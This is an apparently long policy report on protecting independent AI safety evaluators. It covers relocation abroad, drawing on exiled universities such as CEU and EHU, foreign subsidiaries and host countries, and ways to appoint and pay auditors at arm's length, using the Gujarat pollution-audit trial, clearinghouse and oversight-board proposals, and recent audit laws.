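Orbán lost power in April 2026, but CEU did not immediately move back. Its rector, Carsten Schneider, said in Times Higher Education's *University exiled by Orbán to remain abroad after election defeat* (2026) that "you cannot move a university twice" and that Orbán might win again. Conditions for researchers did improve quickly. In 2024 CEU had applied to have its Budapest unit officially recognized as a research site, which would let it invite people from outside Europe on longer visas. Népszava's *Mégis visszatérhet Budapestre a CEU* (2026) reports that the approval came on 28 April, about two weeks after the election. Molnár's *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések* (2026) reports that in December CEU was consulting its staff and students about what to do in Budapest but had made no decision on degree courses.

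### The European Humanities University, from Minsk to Vilnius

A group of philosophers founded the European Humanities University (EHU) in Minsk in 1992, soon after Belarus became independent. President Alexander Lukashenko disliked that it was private and oriented towards Western Europe. In 2004 the education ministry revoked its licence. Lukashenko later admitted that closing it had been his idea, according to the university's rector, Anatoli Mikhailov, in The Baltic Times' *Vilnius, Europe resurrect banished university*.

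EHU had no campus ready abroad, and its students had to transfer to state universities. From the autumn of 2004, EHU International, a small organisation in Vilnius, offered some of them distance courses. The Lithuanian government had invited the university, as DW's *University in exile* (2010) notes, and it reopened in Lithuania in 2005. Some teachers still lived in Belarus and came to Vilnius irregularly, and one student told DW that this made studying difficult.

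The American government, several European governments and private donors funded EHU. In April 2006 the European Union and the Nordic Council of Ministers pledged €2.78 million, which EHU's project manager said would let it survive for three years, according to Times Higher Education. That is under 2% of what CEU's move cost. By then EHU was teaching about 600 students, though it had hoped for 1,000, as many as it had in Minsk. A university can evidently restart on a small budget if a neighbouring government wants it and its students can follow. But EHU restarted smaller, and its managers had to think about the next grant from the beginning.

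Twenty years later, distance still doesn't fully protect EHU. Human Rights Watch's *Belarus* (2026) reports that it had about 1,500 students, around 80% of them Belarusian, when Belarus's Supreme Court declared it an "extremist organization" in April 2026. About 100 students dropped out within a month for fear of prosecution. From 2 June, security officers carried out more than 60 searches and interrogations, mostly of students' relatives. Officers told families that sending money to their children could count as financing extremism, and in at least 20 cases demanded that parents phone their children and press them to leave. Amnesty International USA's *Belarus* (2026) described the campaign as intensifying in September.

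American evaluators face nothing like this. But an organisation abroad can still be pressured through anyone who has family, property or citizenship at home. That could be a serious risk for a Chinese researcher who joined an evaluator in London.

### Choose Europe and other recruitment schemes

Since 2025, several governments and universities have offered money to researchers who want to leave the United States. The best-known university scheme is Safe Place for Science at Aix-Marseille University in southern France. The university announced it in March 2025 with a plan to spend about €15 million on 15 researchers over three years, or roughly €333,000 per researcher a year, including research costs. By mid-April it had received 298 applications and judged 242 of them eligible. It later spoke of hosting about 20 people, and it introduced the first eight researchers in late June.

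Eight people within four months is quick by academic standards. The applications are weaker evidence of how many scientists would leave, since applying is much easier than moving a family to Marseille.

In May 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched Choose Europe for Science, with €500 million for 2025 to 2027. Part of the money funds long grants and larger relocation payments through the European Research Council. Britain's Global Talent Fund offers £54 million to 12 institutions to recruit 60 to 80 researchers from abroad. In December 2025 Canada announced C$1.7 billion over 12 years to attract more than 1,000 researchers.

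Many researchers in the host countries were unimpressed. French scientists pointed out that their government was cutting university and research budgets at the same time, and that young researchers already in France were moving from one short contract to the next. Others complained that the newcomers would get better terms than colleagues of equal merit. Their concerns are reasonable, and Borjas and Doran's findings on Soviet mathematicians suggest that new arrivals can displace local researchers if the number of posts stays fixed. Three-year packages also postpone the problem, because a university that can't afford permanent posts now may not be able to in 2028.

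These schemes would suit an AI safety professor better than an evaluator, because they mostly pay universities to appoint individuals with strong academic records. They therefore have the same drawback for engineers as the rescue programmes, and a team of six would need six successful applications.

### What a second legal entity protects

An evaluator could instead set up part of itself abroad. A branch office is legally the same organisation as its parent, so a creditor's claim or a court order against the parent usually applies to the branch too. A separate company or foundation with its own directors gives more protection. CEU's Hungarian accreditation gave similar protection for a time, remaining in place after CEU had to move its American degrees out of Hungary.

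RAND has a European arm with its own charitable status and offices in Cambridge and Brussels. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has separate non-profit companies in Britain and the United States. RISC-V International, which maintains an open standard for computer chips, moved its legal home from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared American trade restrictions.

A separate entity is most useful for protecting money and staff. If the American parent closed or lost its bank account, the foreign entity could still pay people from its own account, and their contracts would continue under local law. It needs its own reserve, because a subsidiary that relies on monthly transfers from California will run out of money a month after its parent does.

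A foreign bank account would be poor protection against American sanctions. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the British prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his bank accounts in Britain. Banks worldwide need access to dollars, so they often obey American sanctions even where local law doesn't require it. Sanctions on an AI evaluator seem very unlikely, however.

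A foreign entity can publish findings after its parent has closed or become unwilling to publish, provided it holds the material lawfully. It remains bound by any non-disclosure agreement it has signed, and an American court can forbid others from helping the parent evade an injunction. Moving may also reduce the freedom to publish. In an English libel case, the defendant generally has to prove that a damaging statement is true, whereas American law makes it very hard for a well-known company to win. A company suing in England must still show serious financial loss, though.

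Copies of data abroad protect against accidents and a sudden closure. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in San Francisco, began raising money for a Canadian copy of its collections in late 2016. But a copy abroad can still be subpoenaed, because American courts can order an organisation to hand over whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored in another country. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not by itself excuse a party from such an order. American cloud companies that receive a valid warrant must also produce data they hold on servers abroad.

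If OpenAI had subpoenaed an evaluator with a London subsidiary, whether the evaluator had to produce the London files would have depended largely on whether its American staff could open them. An evaluator can keep the American staff out by giving the foreign directors sole control of the files, but then the two teams can't easily work together. It also has to do this before any dispute starts, because moving documents afterwards could amount to destroying or hiding evidence.

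A plaintiff can also sue both entities. X named the Center for Countering Digital Hate's British and American companies in the same California lawsuit.

### What stays under American control

Opening an office abroad does not change who owns the models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can refuse access to a team in Paris as easily as to one in Berkeley. The order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was aimed at foreigners, so a foreign entity might be the first to lose access under another such order.

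Distance from AI developers could also make the best access harder to get. METR's recent work at Anthropic and OpenAI relied on access from inside the companies. The British government's AI Security Institute has opened an office in San Francisco to be near the developers.

Under American law, giving controlled technical data to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even if both people are in the same room in California. Published research is generally exempt, so the rules would mainly affect confidential test results and any model weights a developer had lent. A subsidiary would need legal advice on the rules before its first shared project.

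Staff still need visas from the host country. Most EU countries have a permit for transfers within a company, but it requires three to twelve months' previous employment with the company and lasts at most three years. A new recruit who has just lost an American visa would need another route.

Tax rules for donors cause a more common problem. Americans generally can't deduct gifts made directly to a foreign charity. They can give to an American charity that supports it, as long as that charity keeps real control over the money, and private foundations can give abroad if they do extra checks and paperwork. Britain has also limited its tax relief to British charities since 2024. If the American parent loses its charitable status, the foreign entity may lose most of its income just when it is supposed to take over. Signing an agreement with a second American charity in advance would help.

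### Choosing a host

The main candidates differ in law and money, and all of them have reasons to keep Washington happy.

| Host | Law | Money for AI safety or recruitment | Compute | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Developers' cooperation with testers is voluntary | £66 million a year for its own institute; grants for outsiders | Isambard-AI | Dropped work on bias and disinformation in 2025 |
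| EU states | The Commission can order evaluations of general-purpose models and appoint outside experts | Choose Europe; contracts from the European AI Office | AI Factories | American and industry pressure to loosen digital rules |
| Canada | No general AI law; a bill lapsed in January 2025 | C$50 million over five years for its safety institute | A C$2 billion national plan | Heavy dependence on American trade |
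| Singapore | Ministers can order corrections to statements they consider false | A safety institute based at a university | National supercomputers | Little room to criticise the government; careful relations with America and China |

Britain already has people who do this work, so a small team could recruit there. But outside evaluators who relied on the AI Security Institute's grants would have to follow its priorities as they change or find other donors.

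The EU has the best law because its AI Act is the only one of these regimes that lets a public authority demand access to a model and send in independent experts. Enforcement powers under the Act began in August 2026. However, an evaluator may not need to move to benefit, since METR already works for the European AI Office from California. Member states also vary a great deal. As Hungary shows, a member state can make an institution's work impossible even while an EU court protects it in law for years.

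Canada is close to the American companies, and Montreal has a strong group of safety researchers around Yoshua Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero there in 2025. But in June 2025 the Canadian government dropped a tax on large technology companies to restart trade talks with Washington. It might give up an AI evaluator just as easily if Washington objected to it.

Singapore is useful for joint work between Chinese and Western researchers because both can get there fairly easily. It would suit technical research better than public criticism. Foreign institutions there also depend on local partners. Yale-NUS College, which Yale University set up with the National University of Singapore (NUS), closed in 2025 after NUS decided to merge it into another programme.

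For a team that mainly tests American models and publishes critical reports, Britain is probably the best place for staff, and an EU country a good second choice because of the AI Act. A team that does more theoretical work could reasonably prefer Montreal.

### Moving in a crisis or preparing a branch

CEU and EHU suggest that preparation helps, although two cases can't show how much. CEU had announced its Vienna site before it needed the site, and its enrolled students could finish their degrees. EHU rebuilt only after it had closed, and many of its students ended up in the state system it had tried to offer an alternative to. CEU also had far more money and faced a less brutal government, so preparation explains only part of the difference.

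A permanent branch is expensive for an evaluator that spends $6 million a year. Suppose three people in London cost $600,000 a year in pay and $150,000 in rent, legal advice and accounts. Suppose also that the evaluator would lose nine months of work, worth $4.5 million, in a forced closure at home, and that the branch would prevent the whole loss, which is optimistic. If the London staff did nothing useful in normal years, the branch would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a closure exceeded 750,000 ÷ 4,500,000, or about 17%. If their work were as good as it would have been in California, the only extra cost would be the $150,000, and the threshold would fall to about 3%.

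So a branch makes sense mainly if it is already useful for something else, such as employing good people who can't get American visas. An evaluator with no such use for a branch could register a company, appoint directors, open a bank account and agree with a university on desks and visa sponsorship. If that cost $50,000 a year and saved three of the nine months, it would also be worthwhile at a yearly risk of about 3%. These figures are invented, but legal preparation is so cheap compared with a crisis that a large evaluator has little excuse for skipping it. A group of four people might reasonably put the money into a reserve instead.

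Preparations for a move need to be rehearsed. Students at Central European University had trouble because accreditation, embassy appointments and residence permits each depended on a different office. An evaluator could discover similar problems cheaply by sending one employee abroad for six months before it has to move.

### Influence at home and the charge of foreign interference

The most serious objection to moving is that an evaluator may survive but lose influence. Members of Congress listen to American experts partly because they are American, and Senator Budd based his defence of the government testing centre on competition with China. An evaluator in London would find it harder to be heard in Washington, and the developers might feel less need to respond to it.

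Leaving may also weaken those who stay. The CEU professor Andrea Pető writes in Verfassungsblog's *After Collapse* (2026) that Hungary's remaining universities now have autonomy only as long as they don't conflict with political priorities, and that self-censorship has become a dominant way to survive. CEU's departure removed a wealthy institution that could have objected from inside the country, though it probably didn't cause these conditions, since the government had the votes to reorganise the universities anyway.

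Opponents can then describe the exiled institution as a foreign agent. In the application against EHU, the Belarusian prosecutor alleged that foreign governments had used the university to damage Belarus's interests. In the United States, the House Judiciary Committee called European rules for online platforms a "foreign censorship threat" in a July 2025 report, and the government later barred five Europeans from entering the country on similar grounds. An American evaluator with a Brussels office and European public money would be an easy target for the same accusation, whatever its reports contained.

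The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States at a foreign body's direction to register with the Justice Department. It exempts genuine scientific and academic work, but a subsidiary that lobbied Congress on its British partner's instructions might fall outside the exemption. In February 2025 the department limited criminal charges under the act to cases resembling espionage, a policy that a later attorney general could reverse.

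Moving abroad didn't end political pressure on RISC-V, even though it is a technical body. In 2023, three years after it moved to Switzerland, American lawmakers urged their government to restrict American companies' work on the standard because China was benefiting from it. Most evaluators would take on less political risk by keeping their main office and public voice at home, with a small, openly declared entity abroad, than by leaving. Both entities should publish who funds them and who appoints their directors. A fair-minded senator or journalist could then check those ties, though this won't satisfy a determined opponent.

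## Proposals for appointing and paying evaluators at arm's length

An evaluator with an office abroad still depends on the company it tests if that company chooses it and pays its fee. METR avoids this by refusing payment from AI companies, but it relies instead on donors, who may not want to pay for the routine audits that new laws require. Several proposals would make companies pay for audits without letting them pick or punish the auditor.

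### The incentive to be lenient

An auditor who gives a client bad news may lose that client, and other companies may hear about it and hire someone more lenient. This can distort audits even if every auditor reports honestly, because strict auditors will still lose business to lenient ones.

An auditor gains financially from an honest but harsh report only if:

q × L > p × V

V is the future business the auditor expects from the client, and p is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing it. q is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose a client is worth $1 million a year for five years, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing all of it by 40 percentage points. An honest but harsh report then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure, L must exceed $40 million for honesty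 to be the more profitable choice. If the chance is 20%, L must exceed $10 million.

These numbers are invented, and many auditors would tell the truth even if they lost money by it. But the formula suggests two remedies. An overseer can make exposure more likely or more expensive, or someone other than the client can choose and pay the auditor, so that the auditor doesn't lose business by writing a harsh report.

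### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them. A plant paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

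*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, run with the regulator's help at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| Change | How it worked | Problem it addressed |
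|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers, not the plant, picked the auditor | Plants could shop for a lenient auditor |
| Fixed fee | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result | Auditors could win business by skipping measurements |
| Backchecks | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced | A plant could bribe its assigned auditor |
| Accuracy pay, in the second year only | The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the backchecks | Careful and careless auditors earned the same |

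Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for large violations.

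Duflo's team introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, backchecks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still be valuable to auditors.

### How far the result applies to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in AI, but the market is very different. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while there are only about five frontier developers. One developer could supply a large share of an auditor's income, which makes losing that client a greater threat. Random assignment would also do little if only two qualified auditors were available.

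Backchecks would also be harder for AI evaluations. An engineer could return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, usually within a couple of weeks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A second team could rerun a hacking test if the developer kept the exact version of the model available. For a judgement, such as METR's view that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence, other experts could only review the reasoning.

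Where a second team can repeat the tests, even a modest number of random checks would strongly deter falsification. If each result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten results has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of them will be rechecked.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine or close a plant. An honest report on an AI company may change nothing if no one is required to act on it.

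### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The closest American proposal to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The federation is a non-profit that develops science policy. Its clearinghouse would be a federal body that stands between AI companies and private auditors, and would work as follows:

1. The government sets up the clearinghouse and directly oversees the auditing firms through it.
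2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors who meet minimum standards.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new firms enter the market.
4. When a company needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an accredited auditor with no conflict of interest.

Under random assignment, the company still pays, but it can't reward a friendly auditor with more work or drop a harsh one. Dependable fees could also persuade new firms to hire staff and build tests before they have a famous client, which would make random assignment more meaningful by adding auditors to the pool.

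Voluntary membership is the weak part of the plan, because companies can presumably leave. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year. If one leaves after a damaging report, the clearinghouse loses a fifth of its income, so it has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor with five clients. Congress could solve this by making membership compulsory. A milder solution would combine the clearinghouse with a recommendation from Brundage and colleagues that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. A developer that left would then lose government contracts.

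*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), another memo from the Federation of American Scientists, deals with the classified testing of models' hacking ability that Trump ordered in June. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The memo proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, so they could probably start sooner than a new clearinghouse. But they depend on the Pentagon, which was in open conflict with Anthropic in 2026, and a developer in that position might reasonably doubt that they were neutral.

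### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that would oversee AI auditors without necessarily choosing them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. The board decides which firms may audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, inspects their work and can fine them. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, recorded similar suggestions in an earlier report on AI accountability.

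The AI version would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. It would not be a government agency, so it could revise its methods as fast as private companies do. Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation to have several levels and specialities, since a firm that can check a company's record-keeping may know nothing about biological weapons. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would impose a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

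In the formula, the board raises the chance and cost of exposure, but auditors can still lose business. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of auditors when it created the accounting board, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spoke in favour of it. Brundage and colleagues recognise this gap and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The board and the clearinghouse would work well together, because auditors would still need the board to check their work even if the clearinghouse protected them from losing clients.

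A body like the accounting board is also exposed to politics. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that protected members from dismissal without good cause, and the SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC, but that provision did not become law.

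### Audit laws in California, Illinois and Europe

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

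The narrow definition is good for independent researchers. An academic who tests a released model for dangerous behaviour is probably not doing a covered audit and would not need to register. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would have its own audit rules while national and international standards were still developing. The complaint is reasonable, since an auditor who has to satisfy several registers will charge more.

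Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, Duball and White call this requirement the first of its kind. The California and New York frontier laws have similar definitions and reporting duties but no such audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois law gives auditors steady work that doesn't depend on donors. But auditors still have an incentive to be lenient if developers choose them, as Gujarat's plants chose theirs before the trial.

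In the European Union, developers who sign the safety chapter of the code of practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for developers who searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model. If the developer refuses them access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest arm's-length arrangement now in law, because the developer neither picks nor pays the experts. But the Commission uses this power to investigate particular concerns and has no duty to evaluate every new model.

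### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

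The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves room for eventual laws, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not say who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. The Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, auditors who don't do the work properly can undercut those who do. Gujarat's prices suggest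 that this can happen.

The criticism in both articles is correct, even though it comes from people in the auditing business, who would benefit from rules that kept cheaper competitors out. But accreditation should test whether an evaluator can do the work, because a rule that favoured large established firms could exclude small non-profits that know far more about AI.

### Evaluators placed inside companies

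In September 2026 several AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside them. Many evaluators welcomed this but wanted guarantees. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. Their open letter sets five conditions:

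- **Independence:** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and do not make any payment depend on its findings.
- **Variety:** several organisations with different expertise work at each company, and may say where they disagree.
- **Openness:** evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only for limited reasons and for a limited time.
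- **Protection:** companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding they can count on even after publishing them.
- **Access:** evaluators can see what the company's own senior risk staff can see, and can talk to employees in private.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic meets the condition on payment and nearly meets the one on access. Under the letter, redactions like those in METR's November report could only be temporary. METR's donors protect its funding, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

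A less visible danger is what regulators call capture, in which evaluators gradually adopt the company's point of view. People who share an office with a company's engineers will come to like some of them, rely on them for explanations, and perhaps hope to work for the company one day. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat trial can't settle this, because its auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

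Banking offers a closer but discouraging comparison. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, later said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 but denied her findings were the reason, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. These supervisors had legal powers that AI evaluators lack, so secure pay and access are probably not enough to prevent capture.

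Rotating evaluators would help, and so would a second team outside the company that rechecks some of the work. A new evaluator may need months to learn how a company works, so a compromise would be to replace part of the team each year. The letter also says that embedded evaluators should add to other outside research, not replace it. Otherwise, a company could use one friendly team as an excuse to refuse everyone else.

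### How each arrangement copes with pressure

The table compares the arrangements under three kinds of pressure.

| Arrangement | Hostile government | Hostile company | Lost donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires its own auditor | Fairly safe, unless the state controls licences | Weak, because the company can hire someone milder | Safe, because the client pays |
| Oversight board | Weak if officials appoint its members | Better, because a lenient auditor risks its accreditation | Safe if audited companies fund it |
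| Federal clearinghouse | Weak, because officials control accreditation and assignment | Strong if membership is compulsory | Safe, because fees replace gifts |
| Experts appointed by the EU | Fairly safe from Washington, but exposed to a change of policy in Brussels | Strong, because the Commission can fine the developer | Safe, because public money pays |
| Embedded evaluator funded by donors | Exposed to visa refusals and orders to restrict access | Weak, because the company can end the access | Weak without a large reserve |

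A compulsory clearinghouse would leave a hostile company few ways to hurt an individual auditor. The company could still delay access or sue, so the clearinghouse would need deadlines, penalties and legal protection like the safe harbours researchers have proposed. Losing a large donor would hardly matter. A crash in the AI industry would be more serious, because it could reduce fees and donors' wealth at the same time. The clearinghouse could prepare by keeping a year's fees in reserve.

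A hostile government could do much more damage. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. These include *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. An administration could seek milder reports without changing any of them, by letting a critical auditor's accreditation lapse, assigning the most important models to firms it trusted, or leaving the director's post empty. The government's own AI testing centre has already lost much of its independence through orders and changes of staff.

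A government can also weaken testing by underfunding it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposal to require the American centre to test each model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the strength of the test would depend on the centre's staff and equipment. The institute adds that with about five developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It may be right about speed and about independence from companies, but government-run testing would allow a single administration to interfere with every evaluation.

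Congress could make a clearinghouse harder to misuse. It could require that audits be assigned by public lottery among qualified auditors, which would leave officials no discretion over assignments. It could also let auditors who lost their accreditation appeal in court. Reports could become public after a fixed period, except for any parts a judge agreed to keep secret. Auditors could also seek recognition in California or the EU, so that losing federal accreditation would not end their business. Congress and the president could still agree to abolish the clearinghouse, but they would have to do it openly.

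### Work that audits don't pay for

Audit fees mostly pay for checks that a law or contract already requires. A California auditor will check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. No company would have commissioned Betley and colleagues' research on models trained on insecure code. An audit requirement also wouldn't pay a group like the Midas Project to investigate OpenAI's restructuring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. A company that has passed a narrow audit can point to it when a critic raises a danger the auditor never looked for.

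A clearinghouse could set aside part of its fees for open research. If it collected $100 million a year, 10% would cover an evaluator's entire $6 million budget and leave $4 million for grants to universities and small groups. Scientists outside the clearinghouse could choose the projects, as outside scientists do for philanthropic pooled funds. Companies would probably object to paying their critics, and a hostile government could cut the research money first, since no law would depend on the results.

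Audit fees could help indirectly by letting donors move money from routine testing to criticism and basic research. But donors might also decide that companies now pay for safety research and stop funding it themselves. Auditors would also compete for staff. If compulsory audits created 200 new jobs in a field of a few hundred people, many recruits would probably come from the non-profits and universities that do research no client commissions.
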